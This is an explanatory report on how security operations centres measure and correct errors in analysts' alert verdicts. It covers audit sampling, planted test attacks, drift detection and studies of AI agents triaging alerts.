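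The researchers tested this on more than 60 people who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. For most of them, the model was better than the person's accuracy so far at predicting whether the next label would be right. Using the predictions to correct labels raised accuracy from 59% to 79%, though the model could skip labels when its predictions were too uncertain. The model also needed a record of which earlier labels were right, which a SOC seldom has for alerts its analysts dismissed.

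One version of Simpson and colleagues' method updates a person's whole table after each judgement. It could in principle distinguish a tired analyst from a lenient one, because it tracks missed attacks and false escalations separately.

No known study has tried any of these methods on SOC analysts. The rarity of attacks would again limit what the methods could track. If 1% of alerts are attacks, an analyst who judges 100 alerts a day sees about one attack, far too few to tell whether the catch rate fell between 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. And if the whole team becomes more lenient at the same time, analysts will still agree with one another, so the change will be hard to detect from their verdicts.

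### Weighting by experience or variety

Turcotte and colleagues suggest two simpler remedies for mislabelled alerts in AACT, but have tested neither. The first is to give experienced analysts more weight, though Moosmann and colleagues' results offer little support for this.

The second is to give more weight to an action that several analysts have taken. Twenty dismissals spread across five analysts would then count for more than twenty by one person. This needs only the analyst's name on each verdict, and it works even when each alert has only one verdict, because AACT compares alerts of the same category. It would reduce the influence of someone like the Eindhoven analyst with the 50-packet rule, but it would not correct a bias that all five share, and AACT's threat score may have influenced all of them.

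Turcotte and colleagues are less worried about training than about the live investigation rates. They say customers report most mislabelled alerts, so the labels are usually correct by the time the model trains on them. The live rates, however, use verdicts as they arrive, before anyone has corrected them. Customer reports are more reassuring about needless escalations than about missed attacks, which customers may not notice.

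An analyst may also be good at one kind of alert and poor at another. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) lets each annotator's reliability depend on the case, so one analyst's verdict might count for more on cloud logins and another's on malware. But this requires much more data. The Sophos dataset has about 4,000 categories of alert, and few analysts will have judged many real attacks in even a handful of them.

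### Customers with different rules

All these methods assume that an alert has one right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, for example in medical diagnosis. In a SOC, the right answer can depend on the customer.

Suppose customer A wants to hear about every failed attack, while customer B wants to hear only about successful ones. An analyst who usually works for A will escalate failed attacks when filling in on B's alerts. Dawid and Skene's method would treat these escalations as careless errors, when the analyst was applying the wrong customer's rules. If the SOC pools both customers' verdicts on failed attacks, it might get a label of 50%, which neither customer wants.

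The safest approach is to combine verdicts only within one customer. Turcotte and colleagues found that AACT's predictions depended most on how often analysts had investigated a category for the same customer. But separating customers divides the few real attacks into smaller groups, which makes miss rates harder to estimate. A compromise would be to share the error tables across customers and separate only the labels, as long as the analysts know each customer's rules.

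*VeriTrail* (2025), a paper on checking claims against news articles, gives an idea of how much work it takes to find the cause of each disagreement. It used the majority label for 81% of claims, and the researchers settled the rest themselves. Some disagreements came from mistakes, and others from reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence.

### Correcting the training

A SOC can also leave the verdicts as they are and allow for errors during training. A training algorithm normally compares the model's estimate of the chance of an attack with the recorded verdict. With a noise-corrected loss, it first converts the estimate into the chance that the analyst would *say* "malicious", using our earlier formula for the learned probability, and compares that with the verdict. For the analysts in our example, an estimate of 20% becomes 21%. The model can then learn the true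 probability without corrected labels.

The error rates can come from known answers, or the algorithm can estimate them while it trains the model. Ibrahim and colleagues write that estimating them during training often works better than combining the verdicts first, because it also uses the features of each case. This approach can also use alerts with a single verdict, as long as different analysts handle comparable alerts and the SOC records who gave each verdict.

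When attacks are rare, a small error in the assumed rates can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. Suppose analysts escalate 4% of one type of alert. If they wrongly escalate 1% of harmless alerts and catch 85% of attacks, then about 3.6% of these alerts are attacks. But if the SOC believes they wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts, it would expect more false alarms than there were escalations, and the corrected estimate drops to zero. A SOC that closes alerts when it estimates that fewer than 1% are attacks would then close all of them. No known study has tested such a correction on SOC analysts' verdicts.

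The usual correction also assumes that an analyst's error rates are the same for every kind of alert, so it would not fix the ranking in the example of the distrusted detector.

### Searching for mislabelled alerts

Another approach is to look for verdicts that are probably wrong. A common method is to train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest and list the alerts where it confidently predicts a different verdict from the analyst's. This requires only the alerts, one verdict on each and someone to check the list.

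The search works best for isolated slips, such as one escalation among 500 identical dismissals. But a new kind of attack can look exactly like such a slip, so a search that the SOC allows to change labels automatically may relabel the few real attacks in the data as harmless. The search also won't find a mistake that analysts make every time.

Information from outside the verdicts can expose such mistakes. Researchers staged the attacks in the public AIT dataset, so they knew when each one took place. Turcotte and colleagues found events labelled malicious outside those times and treated them as benign. A working SOC doesn't have a timetable of real attacks, but it may have one for its own security tests.

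Checking the list is not always easy. *CleanPatrick* (2025) describes a benchmark for finding faults in a collection of medical images, based on 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers. Each question got about ten votes on average, and the researchers allowed for the workers' very different skill. They still estimated that 8.4% of the final answers about whether an image was mislabeled were wrong, compared with 1.3% of those about near-duplicate images.

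### Which alerts deserve a second opinion?

Collecting three verdicts on every alert triples the work, but the SOC can avoid much of that work by asking for more opinions only where they might change the result. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) is a useful example from another field.

The researchers had two annotators label each sample and added two more if the first two disagreed. If fewer than three of the four agreed, the researchers added another two. They later used Dawid and Skene's method to identify the weakest annotators and removed them.

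The table shows several such plans applied to our 10,000 alerts. Each plan uses the same three analysts, and a majority vote decides any alert that more than one of them judges.

| Plan | Verdicts needed | Attacks escalated (of 100) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst per alert | 10,000 | 85 | 495 |
| Three analysts per alert | 30,000 | 94 | 72 |
| Two per alert, a third if they disagree | 20,966 | 94 | 72 |
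| More opinions only on escalated alerts | 11,063 | 83 | 48 |
| The same, plus the 1,000 most suspicious dismissed alerts | 12,123 | 92 | 51 |

Calling in the third analyst only after a disagreement gives exactly the same result as always asking all three, with 30% fewer verdicts.

Rechecking only the escalated alerts takes much less work and removes nine in ten needless escalations. But it can't catch the 15 attacks that the first analyst dismissed, and it causes two more to be dismissed. A SOC that wants better labels for attacks has to recheck some dismissals as well.

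The last plan does this and catches almost as many attacks as three verdicts on every alert. At five minutes per verdict, it adds about 180 hours of work instead of nearly 1,700. This result assumes that a model can rank the dismissed alerts well enough to put 12 of the 15 missed attacks in the top 1,000. A random 1,000 would contain only one or two. If the model learned from the same analysts, it may rank the attacks they habitually dismiss at the bottom.

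Analysts could also mark the alerts they are unsure about. In *VeriTrail*, annotators agreed less on claims where someone had reported uncertainty, so these marks can help find difficult cases, though they won't reveal mistakes that analysts make with confidence.

### Labelling alerts in groups

A SOC can free up time for second opinions by judging similar alerts together. *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*, by Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma, tested this on about 611,000 real alerts at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Analysts there had judged each alert individually and "promoted" about 5% for further attention. The paper's system grouped alerts that the same filter had produced in the same run.

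Only 0.03% of the groups contained both promoted and dismissed alerts. The researchers therefore simulated a process in which analysts judge 1% of each group, with a minimum of one alert. If those verdicts agree, the rest of the group gets the same label. If they differ, analysts judge the whole group. This process required 92% fewer verdicts and still identified 99.1% of the promoted alerts, missing about 270 of 31,000.

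Collecting three verdicts on each sampled alert would still have taken 77% less work than collecting one verdict on every alert. The SOC would then have the repeated verdicts that Dawid and Skene's method needs.

Kavaler and colleagues assume that every original verdict was correct, so the 99.1% measures agreement with analysts. The groups may look so uniform partly because an analyst who promotes one alert tends to promote its neighbours. Copying labels also makes a random error behave like a systematic one. If an analyst judges one alert in a group of 100 and clicks the wrong button, all 100 get the wrong label.

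Alerts that fit no group need separate attention. Turcotte and colleagues tested DeepCASE, a system that groups sequences of alerts so that analysts can label a whole group after examining about ten examples. On the AIT dataset, DeepCASE left an average of 8,558 of 127,152 test alerts unscored because they were too unfamiliar, and about three-quarters of those were malicious.

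## Which audits reveal that analysts or the model have drifted?

Suppose analysts at a SOC escalated 10% of odd-login alerts in January and 24% in June. Attackers may have stolen more passwords, or the analysts may have lowered their threshold for escalating. A retrained model may have started closing more of the harmless alerts before analysts saw them. The verdicts alone can't show which happened, and each kind of audit can detect only some of the possible changes.

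| Audit | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of closed or dismissed alerts | Alerts that people would have escalated | Very rare attacks, and mistakes the reviewers share |
| Blind second review | Slips and differences between analysts | Attacks that fool both people |
| Planted attacks | The share of known attacks that analysts catch | Kinds of attack that nobody planted |
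| Old alerts shown again | A change in the analysts' standard | Whether the old or the new standard is better |
| Check of written reasons | Right verdicts reached for wrong reasons | Convincing reasons that were not the real ones |
| Fixed test set | A change in the model | New kinds of attack |

### Sampling closed alerts

An audit sample consists of cases drawn by a fixed chance rule, which people check whatever the model decided. Sophos's sample of the alerts that AACT closes is one example. The number of reviews needed for a simple random sample is:

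reviews = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. If about 1% of closed alerts deserved an investigation, estimating that rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 reviews. At five minutes each, that is roughly 790 hours. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would need only about 1,500 reviews.

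Detecting a change takes more reviews than these figures suggest, because the error rates before and after it are both uncertain. A SOC would need about 2,300 reviews before the change and 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%. If reviewers check only 300 closed alerts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose they have the error rates of the analysts in the last section, who catch 85% of attacks and wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts. If 1% of closed alerts are attacks, these reviewers will object to 5.8% of the sample. If they then become more lenient and wrongly escalate only 4%, the measured error rate drops to 4.8%, and the model appears to have improved. A larger sample would not correct this bias. The SOC would have to investigate the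 roughly 550 alerts that reviewers objected to, which would remove the needless escalations from the count but not reveal the attacks that reviewers missed.

This kind of audit doesn't work when attacks are very rare. At the Illinois SOC's rate of one attack in 13,000 alerts, a random sample of 9,500 alerts would contain 0.7 attacks on average, even if the model had closed every attack.

### Correcting for unequal samples

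A simple random sample contains few alerts from rare categories, so a SOC may review the same number from each category. It then has to weight the results.

| | Common category | Rare category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed alerts | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly closed, among those reviewed | 5 | 50 | 55 |

Dividing 55 by 2,000 gives 2.75%, which greatly overstates the error rate because each reviewed alert stands for 90 closed alerts in the common category but only ten in the rare one. The estimated number of wrongly closed alerts is 5 × 90 + 50 × 10 = 950, which gives an error rate of 0.95%.

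In this example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 2,000. The estimate for the rare category is much more precise, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, compared with 3 points if the SOC had reviewed only 200 alerts from that category. But dividing a sample among too many categories leaves too few reviews in each. Even 9,500 reviews would average only two or three for each of the roughly 4,000 categories in the Sophos dataset.

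### Asking a second reviewer

Laboratories that screen cervical smears have long checked their work by looking at negative slides again. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) explains why this can be misleading. By this measure, most US laboratories report that they catch well over 95% of abnormal slides, but in large blinded studies the figure is around 80%. In one trial, the second look found only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first screener had missed.

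Renshaw and colleagues' laboratory at McGill University in Montreal reversed the order. One person looked quickly at each slide, usually for 45 to 90 seconds, and a different person later screened it fully without knowing the first result. A pathologist settled any slide that either had flagged. Because the quick look also covered the slides that full screening caught, the laboratory could measure how often the quick look flagged those slides and correct for its misses.

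The same method would work on alerts. Suppose a queue contains 100 attacks and the regular analyst catches 80. A second person, who judges the alerts separately, catches 60 of those 80, or 75%. If this person also catches 15 of the 20 attacks that the analyst missed, the SOC can divide 15 by 0.75 and correctly estimate that the analyst missed 20. But if those 20 were well disguised, the second person might catch only five. The SOC would then estimate about seven misses and conclude that its analyst catches 92% of attacks, when the true figure is 80%.

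The McGill laboratory used the method on 51,792 slides over 16 months. It estimated that individual screeners caught between 64% and 100% of abnormal slides, a range that could not be seen from the laboratory's average of 85% to 88%.

It also tested a check that takes much less work, counting how many slides each screener called abnormal. In the first eight months, when the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal slides, this count correlated strongly (0.83) with how many abnormal slides each screener caught. In the next eight months, when the laboratory caught 88%, the correlation was only 0.28. A SOC that watches analysts' escalation rates might therefore notice a serious problem but probably not a modest one.

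Audits also need to guard against hindsight bias. A SOC reviewer who rechecks alerts from a known break-in will look for signs of an attack and may find the original dismissal inexcusable. An audit of Poland's cervical screening programme dealt with this by mixing in other slides. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes how the auditors added two randomly assigned slides for each negative slide from a woman who later developed cancer. Three experienced pathologists judged the whole set independently, and the result counted if at least two agreed.

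### Planting attacks with known answers

A SOC knows the right answer for an attack it has planted, and it can plant as many as it needs. Kersten and colleagues' replayed attacks in Eindhoven worked this way. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC and separately scoring how well it identifies the addresses of the attacker and victims and how well it works out how the attack unfolded.

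Airports have done this on a far larger scale with threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

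About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were not too easy. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and 30% was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 images, depending on the half-year.

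The airport also covertly sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted images. Planted images can therefore be used to compare screeners or detect changes in a team, but they can overstate how many real items the team would catch.

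One reason is that some planted images look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose objects in a tray and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. Analysts could spot a replayed attack in similar ways, for example from a machine name that doesn't exist in the company. They might then learn to recognise tests instead of attacks.

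Planted items can also change the performance they are meant to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched for a rare letter among similar shapes. Adding trials that always contained the letter, with feedback afterwards, helped students find it in the ordinary trials without causing more false alarms. In one experiment with 32 students, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

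Students searching for two letters were given extra trials that contained only one of them, and they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter in the extra trials. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra trials helped by making that letter seem more common, not through feedback alone. A SOC that planted only password attacks might therefore get better at catching those and mistake this for a general improvement.

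A SOC also has to keep planted attacks out of its training data and live statistics. In a system like AACT, whose investigation rates update within minutes, 50 planted alerts from one category could make the model send analysts many more harmless alerts of that kind. Someone needs to keep a confidential list of the planted alerts so the system can exclude them.

### Showing old alerts again

The SOC can check whether analysts changed their standard between January and June by showing them January's alerts again with the original evidence. Because the evidence is the same, any shift in the verdicts has to come from the analysts. Suppose the SOC draws 200 of January's odd-login alerts at random, and analysts escalated 20 of them at the time. The table shows two possible results.

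| | Same standard | Lower standard |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated in January, dismissed now | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Dismissed in January, escalated now | 6 of 180 | 31 of 180 |
| Escalated now | 20 (10%) | 48 (24%) |

In the first case, the analysts are somewhat inconsistent, but their changes of mind cancel out. They still escalate 10% of January's alerts, so the rise to 24% must come from the new alerts. The world may have changed (concept drift), or the model may be sending the analysts different alerts. A sample of closed alerts would help show whether the model's selection has changed. In the second case, overseer drift explains the whole increase.

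The SOC has to sample the old alerts carefully. Suppose it picks 100 escalated and 100 dismissed alerts, and the analysts are as inconsistent as in the first case. They will now dismiss about 30 of the escalated alerts and escalate about three of the dismissed ones, so they will seem to have become far more lenient. Weighting each group by its share of January's alerts corrects this, because the changes in each direction then cancel out (10% × 30% and 90% × 3.3% are both 3%). *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) examines this problem in school tests and warns that although weighting corrects the expected result, the usual significance tests may still not work.

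School testing has used repeated cases for years. Scorers for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a testing programme run by the US statistics agency NCES, mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment alongside the new ones. In 2020, for example, they marked answers that nine-year-olds had given in a 2012 reading test, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. NCES advises that agreement between years should be about the same as agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. In our example, June's verdicts agree with January's on 94% of alerts in the first case and 83% in the second. If two analysts agreed on 94% of these alerts in January, only the second result would be a warning sign.

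This test is harder to run with analysts than with school answers because analysts may recognise a striking alert, and everyone at the SOC will remember one that led to a major break-in. It helps to wait several months before repeating an alert, as in the fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues, and to leave out famous cases. The SOC could also use analysts who never saw the alerts, but the result would then mix changes over time with differences between people.

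The evidence also has to stay the same. An analyst who looks up an internet address in June may learn that attackers used it in April, which nobody could have known in January. The SOC therefore needs to save what the analyst could see at the time, including lookup results.

A change of policy also complicates the test. If the SOC decided in March to escalate every failed break-in, analysts should now judge some of January's alerts differently. The SOC can leave out the alerts that the new policy affects, or it can ask analysts to apply January's rules, though they may find it hard to set aside a rule they use every day. School testing mostly avoids this problem because, according to NCES, scoring guides rarely change after the first full assessment, whereas a SOC's rules can change whenever a customer asks.

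These audits depend on records of who judged what. For each verdict, the SOC should record the analyst, the time, the evidence, the policy in force, the model version and any score shown to the analyst. Later corrections should be added as new entries, so that the original verdict remains available. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a similar append-only log, in which nobody can alter earlier entries, for an AI agent that handles alerts. The log records the network state, the action taken, the version of the agent's policy and the evidence the agent cited.

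With such records, a SOC can also run January's alerts through each version of the model. Earlier tests don't affect the results unless the alerts were in the model's training data.

### Checking the reasons

A verdict can stay right while the reasoning behind it is wrong, as Moosmann and colleagues found with the firewall rule for developers. Reading the reasoning can reveal the error before it causes a missed attack. NAEP supervisors review about 5% of each scorer's work, reading the pupil's answer alongside the score to check that the scorer is applying the guide correctly.

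*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes MESSALA, an AI-based method for checking analysts' reports. In one example, a report dismissed an alert on the grounds that "this poses no issue" and the traffic was for business purposes. MESSALA flagged the report for not explaining how the strange characters that triggered the alert fitted into normal business traffic. The objection is useful because a dismissal with no specific reason gives the next analyst nothing to check.

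The test involved only a few SOC practitioners, and its researchers call for larger tests. This kind of check is also based on what the analyst wrote, which may differ from what they thought. An analyst who dismissed an alert out of habit can add a plausible reason afterwards, and an AI assistant makes that easy.

### Watching one analyst's error rate

Audits often compare one month with another, but a SOC may want to notice a change sooner. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total that rises with each mistake, falls slightly with each correct verdict and never goes below zero. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, give the amounts to add:

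for a mistake: log(R / (1 − p + R × p))

for a correct verdict: log(1 / (1 − p + R × p))

Here p is the normal error rate, and R is the multiple of the normal odds of a mistake that the chart should detect. If an analyst normally gets 10% of checked alerts wrong and the SOC wants to know when the odds have doubled, each mistake adds about 0.6 to the total and each correct verdict subtracts about 0.1. Suppose the chart gives a warning when the total reaches 2.

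| Checked alert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Total | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Four mistakes in nine verdicts are enough to trigger a warning here. An analyst whose error rate stayed at 10% would set off a false warning about once every 250 checked alerts. If the error rate rose to 18%, which doubles the odds of a mistake, the warning would come after about 46 checked alerts on average.

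These numbers are manageable if the SOC plants the alerts, but much less so if the chart tracks missed attacks in the ordinary queue. An analyst who sees one attack a day would need 46 working days to see 46, and someone would have to know which alerts were the attacks.

Charting rare mistakes among all checked alerts has the same problem. Sibanda and Sibanda monitored births at a hospital in Bristol for babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers, the normal rate was 0.6%. They set the chart to detect a 50% increase in the odds, which would take an average of 710 births, but it would give a false warning every 1,730 births. In the hospital's 2005 records, the chart gave its first warning at the 755th birth, when seven babies had been in poor condition and the normal rate predicted about 4.5.

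Suppose a SOC used the same settings for 20 analysts and checked ten alerts a day from each. A false warning would occur about every nine working days, while a real 50% increase in one analyst's odds of a mistake would take about 71 working days to detect. The higher of the two limits that Sibanda and Sibanda tested would reduce false warnings to one every 22 working days, but would lengthen detection to about 130. A warning is therefore a reason to check the data and look for a cause. It doesn't prove that the analyst has got worse, because the analyst may have had harder alerts that month.

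### Comparing a new model with the old one

Before releasing a retrained model, a SOC usually compares it with the current one on recent verdicts. As with Copilot Guided Response, this comparison can miss slow drift in the verdicts. Suppose a model retrained every week copies its analysts perfectly. The analysts escalate 90 of every 100 attacks at first and one fewer each week after that. They never escalate harmless alerts. After 30 weeks, the SOC tests three versions of the model on 100 new attacks, using the analysts' latest verdicts as the answers.

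| | First model | Week 29 model | Week 30 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated | 90 | 61 | 60 |
| Escalations the analysts call false alarms | 30 | 1 | 0 |

The week 30 model looks slightly better than the week 29 model, so it passes, as every earlier model did. Comparing it with the first model would not help, because the first model is the best of the three but looks the worst when judged by the drifted verdicts.

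A fixed test set with independently verified answers would expose the decline. It could include staged attacks, whose timing the SOC knows, and activity that the machines' owners have confirmed is harmless. The first model would catch 90% of the attacks in the set and the latest 60%, regardless of what the analysts now think. The SOC has to keep these alerts, and near copies of them, out of the training data. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend that researchers who test alert filters keep the data in chronological order and report how performance declines over time. They do not say who should verify the answers, which is the most important question here.

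A fixed set of test cases gradually becomes less useful. Attackers change their methods, the company replaces its software, and developers may adjust the model until it does well on those cases. The model can then keep scoring 90% on the set while missing most new attacks. A falling score is still a clear warning, but a steady score is reassuring only about the kinds of attack the set contains.

The airport's planted images may have aged in this way. Screeners found a larger share of them on average over the four years. As scores bunched near the top, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from better screeners and how much from familiar images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. They recommend replacing the easiest images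 when the average approaches 90%.

A SOC could also replace cases in its test set, but the new mix would make this year's score hard to compare with last year's. It can still compare the old and new models by running both on the retired cases and, separately, on the replacements.

### Do audits change outcomes?

There is good evidence that audits can measure performance, but much less that they improve it. No known study has compared SOCs that audit analysts' verdicts with SOCs that don't. The researchers applied the charts to the Bristol hospital's old records, so the warnings could not affect anyone's care.

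In airport screening, performance on planted images predicted who would do well in covert tests, but Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners who saw such images with screeners who did not. The McGill laboratory's detection rate rose from 85% in the first eight months to 88% in the next eight. The checks may have caused this rise, but the laboratory had no comparison group, and the number of screeners in the analysis grew from 11 to 15. Becker and colleagues found in experiments that planted items improved performance, but their participants were students looking for letters.

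Audits can also find that drift hardly matters. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed pupils' results by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, so it has an interest in this result. Drift this small might matter more in a SOC's model, because a small shift near a cut-off can close a whole category of alerts.

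### Cost, gaming and trust

A SOC that is short of time may object to spending 790 hours on alerts that are nearly all harmless. It could start with a quicker check. Wales's cervical screening programme gave every apparently normal slide a second look of about 60 seconds. According to *Technological advances*, this was as good at preventing missed cases as re-examining 10% of the slides at normal speed. At one minute each, 9,500 alerts would take about 160 hours. The SOC would need to know how many attacks such a quick look catches. At least two Welsh laboratories tested their own quick checks by adding slides they knew were abnormal.

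The difficulty with planted attacks is making enough realistic ones. Giving each of ten analysts 100 every half-year would take 1,000. A SOC that judged only the team as a whole would need far fewer, since 100 attacks spread over the ten analysts would be enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about eight percentage points.

*Blind testing in firearms* warns that forensic examiners can recognise their standard tests, which may therefore overstate their accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead sends mock cases through its normal casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the lab did this in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints, after studying how real evidence reached each one. A SOC would similarly have to send planted attacks through its real detectors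 rather than add them to the alert queue by hand.

If tests are frequent, analysts may assume that a real attack is another exercise. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted item may wrongly conclude that it is safe. If an item was planted, the screener has to examine the bag again without it. Analysts should likewise recheck the machine after learning that an alert was a test, in case there is also a real intruder.

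Secret tests can also damage trust, especially if they affect people's jobs. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how testing programmes mix expert-scored answers into scorers' work, then retrain or dismiss those who disagree with the experts too often. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their test scores. In a SOC, penalties for missed attacks could lead analysts to escalate anything doubtful, as customers' fines do.

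A SOC can reduce this risk by telling analysts that it tests them, but not when, and by discussing the results with them, as the airport did after its covert tests. It should also avoid judging individuals on little evidence. An analyst who catches 80 of 100 planted attacks may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so a colleague who catches 85 is not clearly better.

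## Do the same problems arise when AI models are trained on human or AI feedback?

Some SOCs now give the first look at an alert to an AI agent, such as Microsoft's triage agent. The agent is a large language model that can search logs before it reaches a verdict. It becomes an overseer when its verdicts are used to train another system. It also learned from overseers, because developers train language models partly on judgements of their answers.

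### How well do AI agents triage alerts?

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 triage tasks and 25 longer investigations, at roughly the level of a junior analyst. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

A harder test requires the agent to find the evidence itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of activity from the public AIT data, in which researchers had staged the attacks. They gave an agent 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let it search the surrounding records. The agent used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and worked in five ways.

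| Approach | How the agent works | Attacks missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| Self-Refine | Reviews its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Takes the majority of three ReAct investigations | 122 (54%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70%) |

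The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct are calculated from other totals in the paper. The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks, even though Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An agent that searches the wrong hour or the wrong machine will find nothing, and these agents often treated the empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless.

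Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. With Self-Refine, the agent made most of its changes without any new evidence.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The second, which can't see the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict. The third makes the final decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than these approaches did. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attacks. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, only slightly more than the share that came from attacks.

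AIDA's result is probably optimistic, because Tsegai and colleagues designed it in response to failures on the same alerts they used to test it. The alerts are also unusual in that two rules about web server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A SOC could therefore have caught 98% of the attacks in this sample by escalating every alert from those two rules. A conventional model would learn this from a few labels, but the agents had none.

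Nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of a web server. The SOC in Eindhoven doesn't escalate unsuccessful scans, so it might have agreed with many of the dismissals that count as misses here.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI triage system that has been in daily use at Uber for over ten months, monitoring the company's own AI agents for signs of attack. A quick first check passes anything doubtful to a slower one that can look up source code and company policies. The researchers deliberately favoured avoiding false alarms, and on their test set the system caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. However, a system with a true false-alarm rate of just over 1% could still raise none in 260 tasks, and at Uber's 10,000 daily sessions that rate would mean more than 100 false alarms a day.

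### Does an agent give the same verdict twice?

A language model normally generates text partly at random, so it can give the same alert a different verdict on the next run. No known study reports how often this happens in alert triage, but several have tested for it in related security tasks.

In *MARS* (2026), models judged about 60 program files ten times each. The share of files that got the same verdict every time ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the model, the type of file and the method. The models chose from four verdicts, and most set-ups were more consistent on the simpler question of whether to raise an alert. In 17 of 18 set-ups, verdicts were less consistent on malicious files than on harmless ones.

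In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a small model judged each of 8,115 possible software bugs ten times. It gave the same verdict every time on 93.1% of them and switched between "buggy" and "false positive" on 6.3%. But most of the candidates were not bugs, and three runs together found only about three-quarters of what the ten runs reported in total. The Eindhoven analysts likewise agreed on most alerts but much less often on the ones that somebody wanted to escalate.

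Obvious cases probably account for much of the consistency. The security company Snyk found in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) that when models reported a weakness its own scanner had also found, they reported it in all five runs 85% of the time, compared with 14% for their other reports. Some of those other reports may have been correct, and Snyk has an interest in making them look unreliable because it sells the scanner.

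Models also differ in how consistent they are. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three runs, though Google's Gemini came close. It recommends running such a task several times.

A SOC can at least keep an agent's standard from drifting. Li and colleagues keep the model version and its instructions fixed, and they repeat their tests before changing either. The random variation remains, but nobody can hold an analyst's standard constant this way.

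### One reviewer in many copies

Repeated runs help only with errors that vary between runs. Suppose an agent always misses ten of 100 attacks and catches each of the others 90% of the time. One run catches 81 attacks on average. If the SOC runs the agent three times and escalates every alert that at least one run escalates, it catches about 90, but more runs won't catch the ten attacks the agent always misses.

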